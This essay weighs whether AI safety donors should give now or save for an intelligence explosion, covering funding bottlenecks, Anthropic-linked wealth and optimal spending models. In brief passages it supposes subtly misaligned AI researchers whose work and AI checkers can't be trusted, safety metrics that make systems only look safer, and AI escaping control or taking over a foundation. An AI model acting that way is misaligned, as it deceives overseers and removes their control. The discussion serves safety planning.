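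A lack of founders is harder to fix. When Coefficient Giving thinks an important project is missing, its staff have to define the project, find someone able to lead it and persuade that person to leave their job. According to the recruitment post, this takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Many of the best candidates already have well-paid jobs, some at AI companies. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million, but it isn't yet clear how many suitable people will come forward.

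Existing organisations can grow, but it takes time. BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year. If it does, at least three fifths of its staff will have been there for less than a year. New staff need managers who know the field, and other growing organisations want to hire the same managers. Coefficient Giving has said that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

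Plentiful money also attracts weak projects and people who mainly want to be paid, so funders have to be selective. In a 2026 funding round, the platform grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million. Its reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed only 91. A few bad grants can harm the reputation of the rest of the field, which is one reason large funders move cautiously.

The same round is evidence that money was also short. It funded only 33 projects, so at least 58 that reviewers had endorsed got nothing from it. At the average grant size of about $30,000, funding those 58 would have cost less than $2 million.

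### Money or judgement?

People in the field disagree about whether the shortage of money or of staff is worse. In the comments on the recruitment post, someone who has assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that millions were going unspent for lack of staff. They said Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time assessors, who spend a month or two looking into applicants and then recommend millions of dollars in grants. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving could copy this method if it works, and that the fund is doing harm and should stop if it doesn't.

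A Coefficient Giving grantmaker gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other sources is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and nobody has had time to check.
- It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to assess a renewal or a larger grant.

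The grantmaker added that most of the new staff time would go into strategy and finding founders, which part-time assessors don't do.

This answer partly supports both sides. The last two reasons are shortages of staff time, but a donor who already knows and trusts an organisation can fund it without waiting for anyone else's staff. The first reason is a shortage of money from anyone other than the largest funder. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar its own main funder spends on AI safety. So a fund with billions to give is probably limited more by judgement than by money, while a smaller donor who knows a few groups well can still find some that just need money.

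Lobbying is the area most clearly short of money. Coefficient Giving's main funder, Good Ventures, is a private foundation, so it can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. One advocate for giving more to political work said research charities had plenty of money while advocacy groups were still badly short of it.

### How other donors' money changes the sum

Jeff Kaufman set out the crowding argument in December 2025, when Anthropic was still considering a listing. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000 to add. If the donor gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If the donor splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The $100,000 that the donor either gives now or holds back would add 9% to the charity's funding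 this year, but 1% next year.

Kaufman argued that charities can usually do more with funding that rises smoothly than with a sudden jump. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy started to fund it, and he didn't want to repeat that mistake.

The strength of the argument depends almost entirely on how much other donors will give. In his example, if equal percentage increases in a charity's budget do equal good, the second $100,000 would have to grow to about $909,000 within a year to do as much good as it could now. If other donors were going to give only $2 million next year, it would have to grow to $182,000.

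Manifund's $1 billion example depends on the same thing. The donor's share of giving falls so far because Manifund assumes that people who give nothing today will start giving $100 billion a year, at today's prices.

Estimates of new giving to AI safety alone are much smaller. If these new donors gave $7 billion a year on top of the current $1.6 billion, a $1 billion donor's share of the total would fall from 38% now to about 10% later. Under Manifund's rule that impact is proportional to a donor's share of all giving, waiting would then do about a quarter as much good as giving now, rather than a fiftieth.

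A small donor can use this to test whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that existing funders keep giving $1.6 billion a year, that the new donors own the same shares as the small donor, and that doubling total giving halves the good each dollar does. Suppose also that the new donors would give $800 million a year at today's share price. If the shares double, the new donors give $1.6 billion and total giving doubles to $3.2 billion. The small donor then has twice as much money, but each dollar does half as much good, so waiting does as much good as giving now, and more if the shares rise further.

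But if the new donors would give $1.6 billion or more a year at today's share price, **waiting never breaks even, however far the shares rise**. The new donors' wealth rises by the same percentage as the small donor's, and their giving would already match or exceed everything the field gets today.

The test becomes less strict as the field becomes able to use more money well. If the field can use twice as much money equally well, the threshold doubles to $3.2 billion a year. Crowding is therefore a problem only to the extent that money arrives faster than organisations can grow.

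### Will the new money go to AI safety?

Canelakes reported TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion for Anthropic-linked charity. About half of that is Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, and the rest is employees' pledges and the match. The co-founders' pledges would add almost $130 billion at the same share price of $95.

Neither figure shows how much will go to AI safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

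The forecaster behind the $7 billion figure tried to estimate the part that matters here, before Anthropic had announced the fund. The guess was that about 7% of the company's ownership would pay for good AI safety work:

| Owners | Fraction of the company | Fraction of that going to good AI safety work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
| Outside investors | 65% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

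The total is 7.5%, which the forecaster rounded down to 7%. At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $105 billion.

The staff figure looks too high. It amounts to about $52 billion at the listing price, but TechCrunch estimates that employees' pledges and the match are together worth only about $66 billion at that price, so four fifths of that money would have to go to good AI safety work. Anthropic says that earlier pledges and the fund together commit roughly 20% of its shares, EconoTimes reported. Subtracting the fund and the founders' pledges leaves a larger sum for employees' pledges and the match, around $110 billion. Even then, nearly half would have to go to AI safety, and the staff who are giving have many other interests.

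How quickly the donors give matters as much as how much they own. Pollard cites a widely read estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that wealth from the leading AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy across all causes. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, compared the sum to four or five Gates Foundations, if the donors spend 10% of their assets a year. He also said his organisation had "basically no idea" what would happen.

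A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* noted that in two earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year, but also thought Ransohoff's estimate might be much too low. The historical rate is therefore not a prediction, but the difference between 10% and 1% is large enough to determine whether waiting makes sense.

Take the $105 billion guess at face value. If its owners gave away 10% a year, AI safety would receive $10.5 billion a year, more than six times its current funding and far above the $1.6 billion threshold. At 1.5% a year it would receive just under $1.6 billion, and the shares would have to grow more than 60-fold for waiting to break even. At 1% a year they would only have to triple. (Nearly a third of the $105 billion belongs to outside investors, some of whom already fund AI safety, so these figures somewhat overstate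 the new money.)

The philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis, whom Pollard interviewed, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors did. But he said few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

### Could the field keep up?

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models new money from two sources, Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation. In its main scenario, annual funding for AI safety jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays roughly level, but the field can responsibly use only $920 million in 2028. The field can't use a full year's funding until 2033, and by the end of 2032 about $20 billion has piled up.

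These capacity figures look much too low. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which is more than the model's figure for what the entire field can use in 2028. Chuzeville started from total funding of $220 million in 2025, but Coefficient Giving committed $351 million that year.

In the model, capacity grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year until 2028, close to the forecaster's estimate of the field's growth. If capacity instead starts at $1.6 billion in 2026 and grows at that rate, the field can use $4.1 billion in 2028 and $6.6 billion in 2029. If existing funders also keep giving $1.6 billion a year, about $6 billion would go unused in 2028 and 2029 combined, and from 2030 the field could use everything it received each year.

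This optimistically assumes that whatever the field spends today is spent well. It is also little reassurance to a donor who expects transformative AI in 2029, because the backlog would build up in the years when they most want the money used. These limits could change completely if donors can later pay for AI labour instead of human staff.

### Delay and rival causes

The OpenAI Foundation shows how slowly a large fortune can turn into grants. By late September 2026 it had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. Chuzeville valued the foundation's stake at more than $220 billion, so the payouts were less than 0.1% of that. The foundation was still hiring its AI resilience staff.

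Anthropic's employees must first wait out the lock-up, and may then leave their shares in donor-advised funds (DAFs). Americans had more than $326 billion in DAFs in 2024, and over a third of the accounts make no grants in a given year. But Adam Nash, who runs the DAF provider Daffy, told Pollard that he expects younger donors in AI to give faster.

Other causes have strong claims on the same money. The Center for Global Development's series *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, and that developing new vaccines for the world's poorest people would be a good use of the money. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work influenced many of these donors, called the AI wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to causes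 other than AI safety.

Donors and charities can also plan for new money that doesn't arrive. When FTX's founder became a major donor in 2022, many people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations. After FTX collapsed, funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, but more people were competing for it, so good projects found it harder to get grants. A donor who had kept some money back could have done an unusual amount of good that winter. But early grants that help organisations expand carry a risk, because someone has to pay the larger salary bill in later years.

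### Work that lab-linked donors may avoid

Even very large donations could leave some kinds of safety work short of money. In an online debate about donors who grew rich from Anthropic, one critic expected most of their money to go to inoffensive technical research, much of it similar to what AI companies already do. The critic thought trying to pause AI development was the most important work, and didn't expect these donors to fund it.

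Someone replied that Anthropic had publicly supported building the means for a verified slowdown, and had said it would expect to take part if other leading developers did. The critic answered that the company seemed to be behaving like a competitor in a race. Neither could show what Anthropic's 5,300 staff would do with their own money, and the staff are unlikely to agree with one another.

Jaan Tallinn is one counterexample. He invested early in Anthropic, yet Manifund lists speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches among his funding priorities. He provided about $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026.

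Some organisations can't accept lab-linked money. A group that tests or criticises AI companies loses credibility if those companies' owners pay its salaries. METR, for example, can't take grants from the OpenAI Foundation. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that it would by default donate its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

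Crowding is therefore a much better reason to hurry with some grants than with others. Donors to interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally, can expect many other funders to join them once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, so their money will probably go further before then. A campaign for a pause may still have only a few donors in 2029, so someone who wants to fund one needn't worry much about being crowded out, though they may have other reasons to give early, such as a bill before Congress. If the donor's own wealth is in Anthropic shares, a watchdog that refuses money from the industry might turn them down even after they sell.

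## Could money do more once AI can do the work?

A shortage of grantmakers, founders and managers is the main limit on safety spending today. If AI systems could do most of their work, a donor could buy far more research without hiring anyone. Will MacAskill thinks this is a reason for large donors to keep most of their money until that happens.

MacAskill made the case in July 2026 in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation with Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI progress could accelerate. Forethought described it as an informal discussion of early-stage research. A second episode with MacAskill, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, followed in October. At the end of November, Forethought's *William MacAskill* page still listed no paper on saving for the intelligence explosion, so most critics have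 had to respond to a podcast conversation.

### The case for waiting

MacAskill and Davidson argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect to multiply their money, plausibly by 10 to 100 times, because the market doesn't seem to have priced it in. At those returns, each later dollar needs to do only a tenth to a hundredth as much good as a dollar now for waiting to match giving now, provided the later grant is made and still matters. The 15-fold gain considered earlier for AI shares is near the bottom of this range, and even that requires AI companies to own most of the world's wealth. A commenter on Manifund's reply objected that if such returns were easy to get without much risk, anyone able to earn them should start a trading firm.

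The second part of the case is that donations can still be useful after AGI arrives. Suppose AI systems match human researchers in 2030, but people don't settle who controls the most powerful systems, or how to keep them safe, until 2033. Donors would then have three years in which their money could buy AI labour and still affect the outcome. MacAskill and Davidson would spend most philanthropic money in that period. The argument fails if the outcome is settled within weeks of AGI.

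They also expect AI labour to remove the hiring problem. Today, an organisation needs years to recruit and train enough people to grow from 10 researchers to 1,000. With AI systems that can replace human staff, it could grow as fast as it could pay for computing power.

Finally, they expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains". When AI makes thinking cheap, anything that mostly requires thought should become cheaper relative to everything else, and large institutions may take years to adjust. One of their examples is patents, which reward inventors for expensive research with a temporary monopoly. That makes much less sense if AI can do the research cheaply. A donor might pay to develop a new drug and let anyone manufacture it, while drug companies and governments were still working under the old rules. Donors might also pay for wider access to superintelligent medical, financial and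 strategic advice, which could otherwise go only to a small elite.

MacAskill and Davidson also discussed reasons for doubt. Other donors' money may crowd out a donor's own, heavy spending may attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world may have fewer good opportunities left. Donors' values may also drift during a long wait, though donors can bind themselves by handing the money to an independent foundation.

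They and their critics may disagree partly because they have different priorities. As one commenter pointed out, MacAskill thinks the futures open to humanity, if it survives, vary enormously in value, so aiming for the best ones could matter more than preventing extinction. During the intelligence explosion, people may make many of the choices that determine which of these futures they get, and a donor who had waited would have the most money then. Someone who mainly fears that AI systems will escape human control early in the explosion needs much of the work done before it starts.

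### From money to safety work

Suppose a donor has $100 million once AI systems can do most research. The donor would buy computing power to run many copies of an AI researcher on chosen problems, then check their work.

The donor first needs access to a good model. The simplest way is to pay an AI company to use its model on its chips. But a company may hold back its best systems because they are dangerous or because it earns more by using them for its own research. In October 2026, Avi Parrack noted in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* that OpenAI had cancelled a release that year. A donor could instead rent chips and run an open-weight model, but that model might be too weak to do the most valuable research, or too different from the systems whose risks the donor wants to study.

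Computing power could also become very expensive. In an intelligence explosion, AI companies would want the same chips to speed up their own research, and they could probably outbid a charity. If a donor's money grows tenfold while the price of an hour on a chip grows fivefold, the money buys only twice as many hours. Better software would let each hour do more work, which might offset some or all of the price increase. A donor can also sign contracts for computing power years ahead, or practice a form of mission hedging by holding shares in chipmakers that should gain if chips become scarce.

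Even with plenty of chips, money can't fully make up for lost time. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and running more copies of an AI researcher doesn't remove that wait. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival might do research only 1.9 times as fast. If the same pattern held for larger differences in computing power, 10 times as much would make research about 3.3 times as fast.

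That greatly affects the value of waiting. Suppose a donor could either spend $10 million a year on AI researchers for four years, or let the whole $40 million grow tenfold and spend $400 million in the last year. Waiting makes that year's budget 40 times as large, but research goes only about 6.6 times as fast. The donor gets the equivalent of 6.6 years of work at the slower pace instead of four, so ten times the money buys 65% more research. If the money had only tripled, waiting would have produced less research than spending steadily. This comparison leaves out improvements in AI, which favour waiting and could easily outweigh the other effects. It also assumes a single line of research. A donor who split the money among unrelated problems would lose less by spending it all at once.

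### Which results could a donor trust?

MacAskill and Davidson would have AI systems research biodefence, information security and interpretability. They would also fund neglected fields that need no laboratory, such as population ethics (how to value futures with different numbers of people) and social choice theory (how to combine many people's preferences into one decision).

Results in some of these fields are much easier to check than in others. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought in November 2026, divided the work of making AI systems do what people intend (alignment) into three kinds:

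| Kind of work | What it involves | How well AI could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Designing and running experiments towards a given target | The best fit for current abilities |
| Conceptual research | Working out what the target should be and how to measure it | Harder, because nothing clearly shows whether the work is making progress |
| Direct work | Making a particular system safer, for example by auditing its training data | Partly possible already, but hard to be confident in before the conceptual research improves |

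A donor could probably buy automated safety experiments first, because they need nearly the same skills as ordinary AI research, which AI companies are already trying to automate. But running many experiments that optimise a flawed measure of safety could make systems look safer while making them less safe. Cotton-Barratt warned that following the best available measures might produce worse results than following researchers' best guess about how to train a safe system. He also thought that automating conceptual research well would nearly solve the whole problem, so the most helpful results are also among the hardest to verify.

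A related development may let donors buy single, very difficult results. James Tillman, also at Forethought, described AI models that keep improving as they use more computing power on a task, far past the most they used on any one task in training. Previously, a company that wanted a model to use a huge amount of computing power on one problem had to train it on many problems of that size, which was much more expensive. Tillman expects the method to work best where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or cybersecurity. A donor might therefore be able to buy a proof that a piece of software has no security flaws, but would struggle to buy a convincing theory of population ethics this way.

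Someone also has to check the research. Say the $100 million buys 10,000 reports in six months, and the donor employs 20 specialists who can each check four a week. They would check about 2,000, or a fifth of the total. Other AI systems could check the rest, but if the AI researchers were subtly misaligned, checkers built in the same way might be too. So a donor who expects to buy AI research later has good reason to start training people now to judge it.

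If access, price, time and trust each have an independent 70% chance of turning out well enough, there is only a 24% chance that all four will. If a dollar of AI labour did as much good as a dollar of human labour does today, waiting would still be worth 2.4 times as much as giving now with tenfold growth in the money, but only 0.72 times as much with threefold growth.

### Estimates of what a million dollars buys

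The forecaster who put the cost of funding safety nonprofits at $7 billion also estimated how much good donors could do with $1 million of today's money before, during and after the intelligence explosion. Each estimate is measured in units of the good done by cutting the chance of an AI takeover by one in a million. The later estimates include the growth from investing the money until then.

| When donors spend the money | What it buys | Units of good per $1 million |
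|---|---|---|
| Before the explosion | Work by AI safety nonprofits | About 1.5 |
| During it | Computing power, mainly for AI labour and experiments | About 0.4 with average investing, perhaps 1 with better investing |
| After it | Influence over how people or AI systems use the resources of space | About 0.5 |

By these figures, a donor who holds $1 million to spend on computing power later does between a third and nearly three quarters less good than one who gives it to nonprofits now. The forecaster calls the estimates unstable, and "very unstable" for computing power, because donors may not be able to buy it or use it well. The forecaster still ranks nonprofits first, even though they list buying computing power as their own main project and are trying to interest others in it.

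The last figure depends heavily on investment growth. It assumes that the donor's fraction of the world's wealth grows 150-fold, so each later dollar, measured as a fraction of world wealth, does only about 1/450 as much good as a dollar given to nonprofits now. If the fraction grew 15-fold instead, the figure would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The forecaster thinks money is unlikely to buy this kind of influence at all. The estimate is this high only because the stakes would be so large if it did.

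The forecaster puts nonprofits first but would spend most AI safety money on computing power, because nonprofits would need only a small fraction of the money the forecaster expects. The 1.5 figure is what the next million achieves at today's level of spending, and it should fall as spending rises.

If doubling total giving halves the good done by each further dollar, as assumed earlier, we can estimate roughly when saving for computing power would become as good as giving now. Nonprofits now receive about $1.6 billion a year. The figure for nonprofits would fall to 1 at $2.4 billion a year and to 0.4 at $6 billion. If the estimates are right, donors as a group should therefore raise their yearly giving to somewhere between those amounts before saving for computing power becomes the better use of the next dollar. Total giving could pass $2.4 billion within a year at its recent rate of growth,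 but it is still well below $6 billion. The crossover would come later if the field found more good projects, or if large savings reduced the value of each further hour of computing power.

### 5% or 30–50%?

Manifund replied to MacAskill in August 2026, after seeing his unpublished draft. It attributes to the draft a figure of 5% of a large donor's budget, and its own figure is 30–50%. Spread evenly from August 2026 to the end of 2029, the first comes to about 1.5% a year and the second to about 9–15%.

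MacAskill sorts a donor's options into making ordinary grants, investing to make larger grants later, and preparation, which means spending now to make later giving faster and more effective. He thinks preparation will often be best. He also sees good opportunities to give now, perhaps worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund agrees with much of this but thinks ordinary grants are nearly the same as preparation, because they create the organisations that later donors will need.

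Some grants made now also help with later giving. A donor who pays a new group to develop better measures of AI safety gets research now and an organisation that could direct AI researchers in 2030. But a grant for experiments that an AI system could repeat in an afternoon in 2030 helps with later giving only if it teaches someone a lasting skill, or if the results are needed sooner. Cotton-Barratt thinks that cheap automated experiments would make it more valuable to decide well in advance what they should measure. Someone who accepts MacAskill's case can therefore still find plenty to fund this year.

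The right percentage also depends on how much money donors have. If the safety field's capacity grows as assumed earlier, it can use about $13.2 billion from 2027 to 2029. Existing funders would provide $4.8 billion of that at their current rate, leaving room for $8.4 billion more. If lab shareholders have the $105 billion for AI safety that the forecaster's guess implied, the field could absorb 8% of it by the end of 2029, close to MacAskill's figure. If they have $30 billion, it could absorb 28%, close to Manifund's. Both percentages could be reasonable advice for donors who expected different amounts of money to arrive.

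Manifund would object that this considers too few uses for the money. It suggests spending on elections, buying Hampshire College, and putting $100 million into its own programme, which lets chosen individuals make grants. These suggestions show that a donor could easily spend hundreds of millions of dollars, but they are no evidence that the money would do more good than computing power would later. Manifund also has an interest in the answer, since it moves money from donors to projects.

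Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went further than Manifund. In a passage that a reader posted under Manifund's reply, he argued that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to make the explosion go well. He accepted that donors could still hedge against other futures.

### What needs calendar time?

Manifund's best argument for giving more before 2030 is that organisations and donors both need time to become good at their work. A new organisation has to work out what to do, learn who wants its help, build trust among its staff and earn a reputation with outsiders. AI labour might speed up the first two, but it would help less with trust and reputation.

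Donors need practice too. Suppose a donor can triple their grants every year without lowering their quality, and wants to be ready to give $8 billion in 2030. They would have to give about $100 million in 2026, and $4 billion in total by the end of 2029. That is 40% of a $10 billion fortune but only 5% of an $80 billion one, so the need for practice supports Manifund's figure only for some donors. AI advisers might also allow a faster increase. Manifund names the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of going quickly from small gifts to huge ones, and doubts that this works well, but gives no evidence about how her grants turned out.

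According to Forethought, MacAskill also has a similar worry about his own argument, that giving away large sums well may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time, which no amount of thinking can speed up.

For example, a programme to protect hospitals from engineered viruses might need four trials of six months each, with three months of analysis after each. Without AI, this takes three years. AI could cut each analysis to a day, but the trials would still take two years. If the intelligence explosion lasted one year, a donor who waited for it to begin would finish only two of the trials before it ended, while a donor who had paid for the first two beforehand could finish all four.

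Some preparation for disasters has the same problem. A commenter who works on resilience wanted donors to fund pilot factories and crop trials in simulated nuclear-winter conditions well before AGI. AI can help design the experiments, but a field trial still takes a growing season.

Learning about values may have a similar limit. Stefan Torges argued in an essay for Forethought that AI can quickly teach people facts, but that changing what someone values requires them to live through the change. AIs might produce a century of work on population ethics in a month, but the people in charge might still need years to decide whether they believed it. A donor who hopes to influence decisions during a short explosion can't assume that better arguments will be accepted in time.

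### Would waiting hand the decisions to AI?

Manifund has a more basic objection to MacAskill's suggestion that a donor might "offload" the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". It thinks that giving such a system hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment would amount to letting AI take over.

The objection is strong against a foundation run entirely by AI. Before donors could safely hand over the money, someone would have to make an AI system trustworthy, which is the problem the money was meant to solve. A donor who saves every dollar for that system funds none of the work needed to build it. By Torges's argument, the donor would also have to choose which AI system to trust, and asking an AI for advice wouldn't remove the need to choose.

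Donors can pay for AI systems to do research without giving them control of the fund. People can choose the problems, limit the budget, test the results and stop the work. Cotton-Barratt describes a possible sequence in which experiments and direct safety work prevent a catastrophe long enough for AI to take over the harder conceptual research. A donor could pay for the early stages of this while keeping control of the money.

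Manifund wants donors to use more AI for good now, while people still have some power over it. A donor who spends a few million dollars on research done by AI in 2027, and has experts check it carefully, would learn which kinds of results they can trust while mistakes still do little harm. This spending counts as preparation on MacAskill's view and as giving now on Manifund's.

### Small donors

MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, partly because they can give everything to the best current opportunity they know of without filling its need for funding.

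Buying AI research also has costs that don't shrink with the budget. The donor must negotiate access, choose problems and find experts to check the work. If that costs $500,000, it is 0.5% of a $100 million project but more than a small donor's entire fund. Small donors could solve this by pooling their money or giving it to a larger fund when the time comes, but they would still have given up a grant that, by the forecaster's estimates, does at least one and a half times as much good today.

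## What yearly spending rate do mathematical models recommend?

Large donors who want to give some money now and save the rest have to decide how much to spend each year. A few people have built mathematical models to calculate the best spending rate, the percentage of its money that a fund spends each year.

One simple model treats all AI safety donors as a single fund. Someone develops AGI at an unknown date. If the fund has paid for enough safety research by then, the outcome is good; otherwise, everyone dies. Nobody knows how much research is enough. Once a decade, the fund chooses how much to spend and invests the rest. After a good outcome, it can use the leftover money for other purposes, and each doubling of that money adds the same amount of welfare.

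The model uses log-normal distributions for both unknowns, the date of AGI and the amount of research needed. If the median wait for AGI is 30 years, for example, a wait of less than half that (15 years) is as likely as one of more than double (60 years).

| Median date for AGI | Recommended spending |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI hasn't arrived |
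| Around 2050 | At most about 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The model supports the intuition its author wanted to check, that shorter timelines are a reason to spend faster. The author put much less trust in the exact percentages. The model assumes, for instance, that a fund can turn any amount of money into research instantly.

### Money, research and influence

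A more detailed model, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), gives much higher rates. Cook and Corlouer concluded that donors as a group should spend at least 5% of their AI safety money each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that donors were spending at most 3% a year.

Their model also has a single fund, but it buys two things. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence is the fund's ability to affect how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or through policy. Three equations describe how the stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change over time. With the authors' best guesses filled in, they are:

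- M′ = r × M − x − y
- R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03 × R
- I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

A prime means the change per year. Money grows at rate r, and the fund spends x a year on research and y on influence.

The powers 0.3 and 0.2, called the returns exponents, are below 1, so returns diminish. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as much new research, and doubling spending on influence produces about 1.15 times as much new influence.

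The last term in the second and third equations represents decay. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI changes. Influence loses 25% a year, so half of it is gone in under three years. The I^0.3 term makes influence easier to gain for a fund that already has some. Research has a similar term, but the best guess for its exponent was zero, so it drops out. The factor c represents competition, and falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, when influence costs 50 times as much as in 2015.

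Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

- S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

This formula gives a higher preparedness when research and influence are balanced. A fund with 50 units of each has a preparedness of 50, while one with 100 units of research and no influence has 18.

The chance that AGI goes well, Q, is a logistic function of preparedness, which has an S-shaped graph:

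- Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (S − S₀)))

S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and k sets how steep the curve is. In the medium-difficulty case, k is 0.1 and the chance of success would be 10% if AGI arrived immediately. Successive increases of 10 units in preparedness raise that chance to 23%, 45%, 69% and 86%, with the second and third increases adding the most. In the hard case, the chance starts at 4%, and the first 10 units raise it only to 6%.

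Finally, the fund tries to make this total as large as possible:

- U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−d × t) dt, from now onwards

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, so the integral averages the chance of success over all possible arrival dates. The discount rate d is 2% a year and mainly accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that could make the work useless.

### What an optimal-control solution is

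Optimal control finds the best path over time rather than a single best value. Here, the path is how much to spend on research and on influence at every date, given that each year's spending changes what the fund has left for later years.

The standard method gives each stock a shadow price, the amount by which one more unit of it at a given date would raise U. Call the shadow prices of money, research and influence A, B and C. The method then combines them in an expression called the Hamiltonian:

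- H = Q × p × e^(−d × t) + A × M′ + B × R′ + C × I′

On the best path, no small change in x or y can raise H. For research, this means B × 0.3 × x^(−0.7) = A, so the last dollar spent on research does as much good as a dollar saved. The value of a dollar must also fall as fast as money grows. If $1.00 becomes $1.20 in a year, a dollar next year must do 1/1.2 as much good as a dollar now.

This is the earlier break-even condition between a grant now and a grant later, applied to the last dollar spent each year. If waiting were better for that dollar, the fund would spend less now, which would raise the value of the next dollar spent now, until spending and waiting were equally good. By the end of the period, the fund has spent everything.

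The equations have no neat solution, so Cook and Corlouer used a computer to search for the best spending schedule. They warn that the search doesn't always find it.

### From 5% to 35%

These were the main inputs, with the range that the authors thought had a 90% chance of containing the right value:

| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Money for AI safety | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
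| Growth of that money at first | 20% a year | 5–40% |
| Growth in the long run | 8.5% a year | 3–15% |
| Returns exponent for research | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Returns exponent for influence | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5–5% |

The estimates are Cook's, and Corlouer didn't necessarily endorse them. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more".

The recommended rates below are averages for 2022 to 2030. For the two ranges, the paper gives slightly different figures in different places.

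| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Shorter timelines raise the recommended spending rate at nearly every level of difficulty. The effect of difficulty depends on how far off AGI is. If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the fund is on the flat early part of the S-shaped curve, where a little more preparedness barely helps, so it does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. If AGI is only eight years away, the fund has no time to save, so it spends quickly.

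Following the best schedule matters less than this wide range of rates suggests. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised U by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, 15% with a 2040 median, and less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. A donor with long timelines may lose very little by missing the ideal rate by a few percentage points.

A month later Cook added a simulation that drew most of the inputs at random instead of using best guesses. The best constant rate was only 4–6% a year. If the fund could change its rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. Cook called these results preliminary because they came from few samples. For donors who are unsure about everything in the table, they are probably a better guide than the 35% figure, which is right only if timelines are short and the problem is hard.

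### A two-year example

The simple model's recommended rate is at most 5% a year, even when AGI is ten years away. Cook and Corlouer's rates are much higher, and much of the difference comes from how returns diminish in each model.

Suppose a fund has two units of money, and any money it holds for a year doubles. Each year's research equals that year's spending to the power 0.3. Spending one unit now and the other after it has doubled yields 1 + 2^0.3, or 2.23, units of research. Waiting a year and then spending all four units yields 4^0.3, or 1.52. The last column shows the same plans when returns don't diminish.

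| Plan | Spent in year 1 | Spent in year 2 | Research, exponent 0.3 | Research, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything now | 2 | 0 | 1.23 | 2 |
| Spend one unit each year, before growth | 1 | 2 | 2.23 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 1.52 | 4 |

With the 0.3 exponent, splitting the money evenly produces nearly 50% more research than waiting, even though waiting gives the fund a third more to spend. For waiting to match the split, money would have to grow about 130-fold in the year instead of doubling. Waiting produces more than the even split once the exponent exceeds about 0.69, and it is the best option if returns don't diminish at all.

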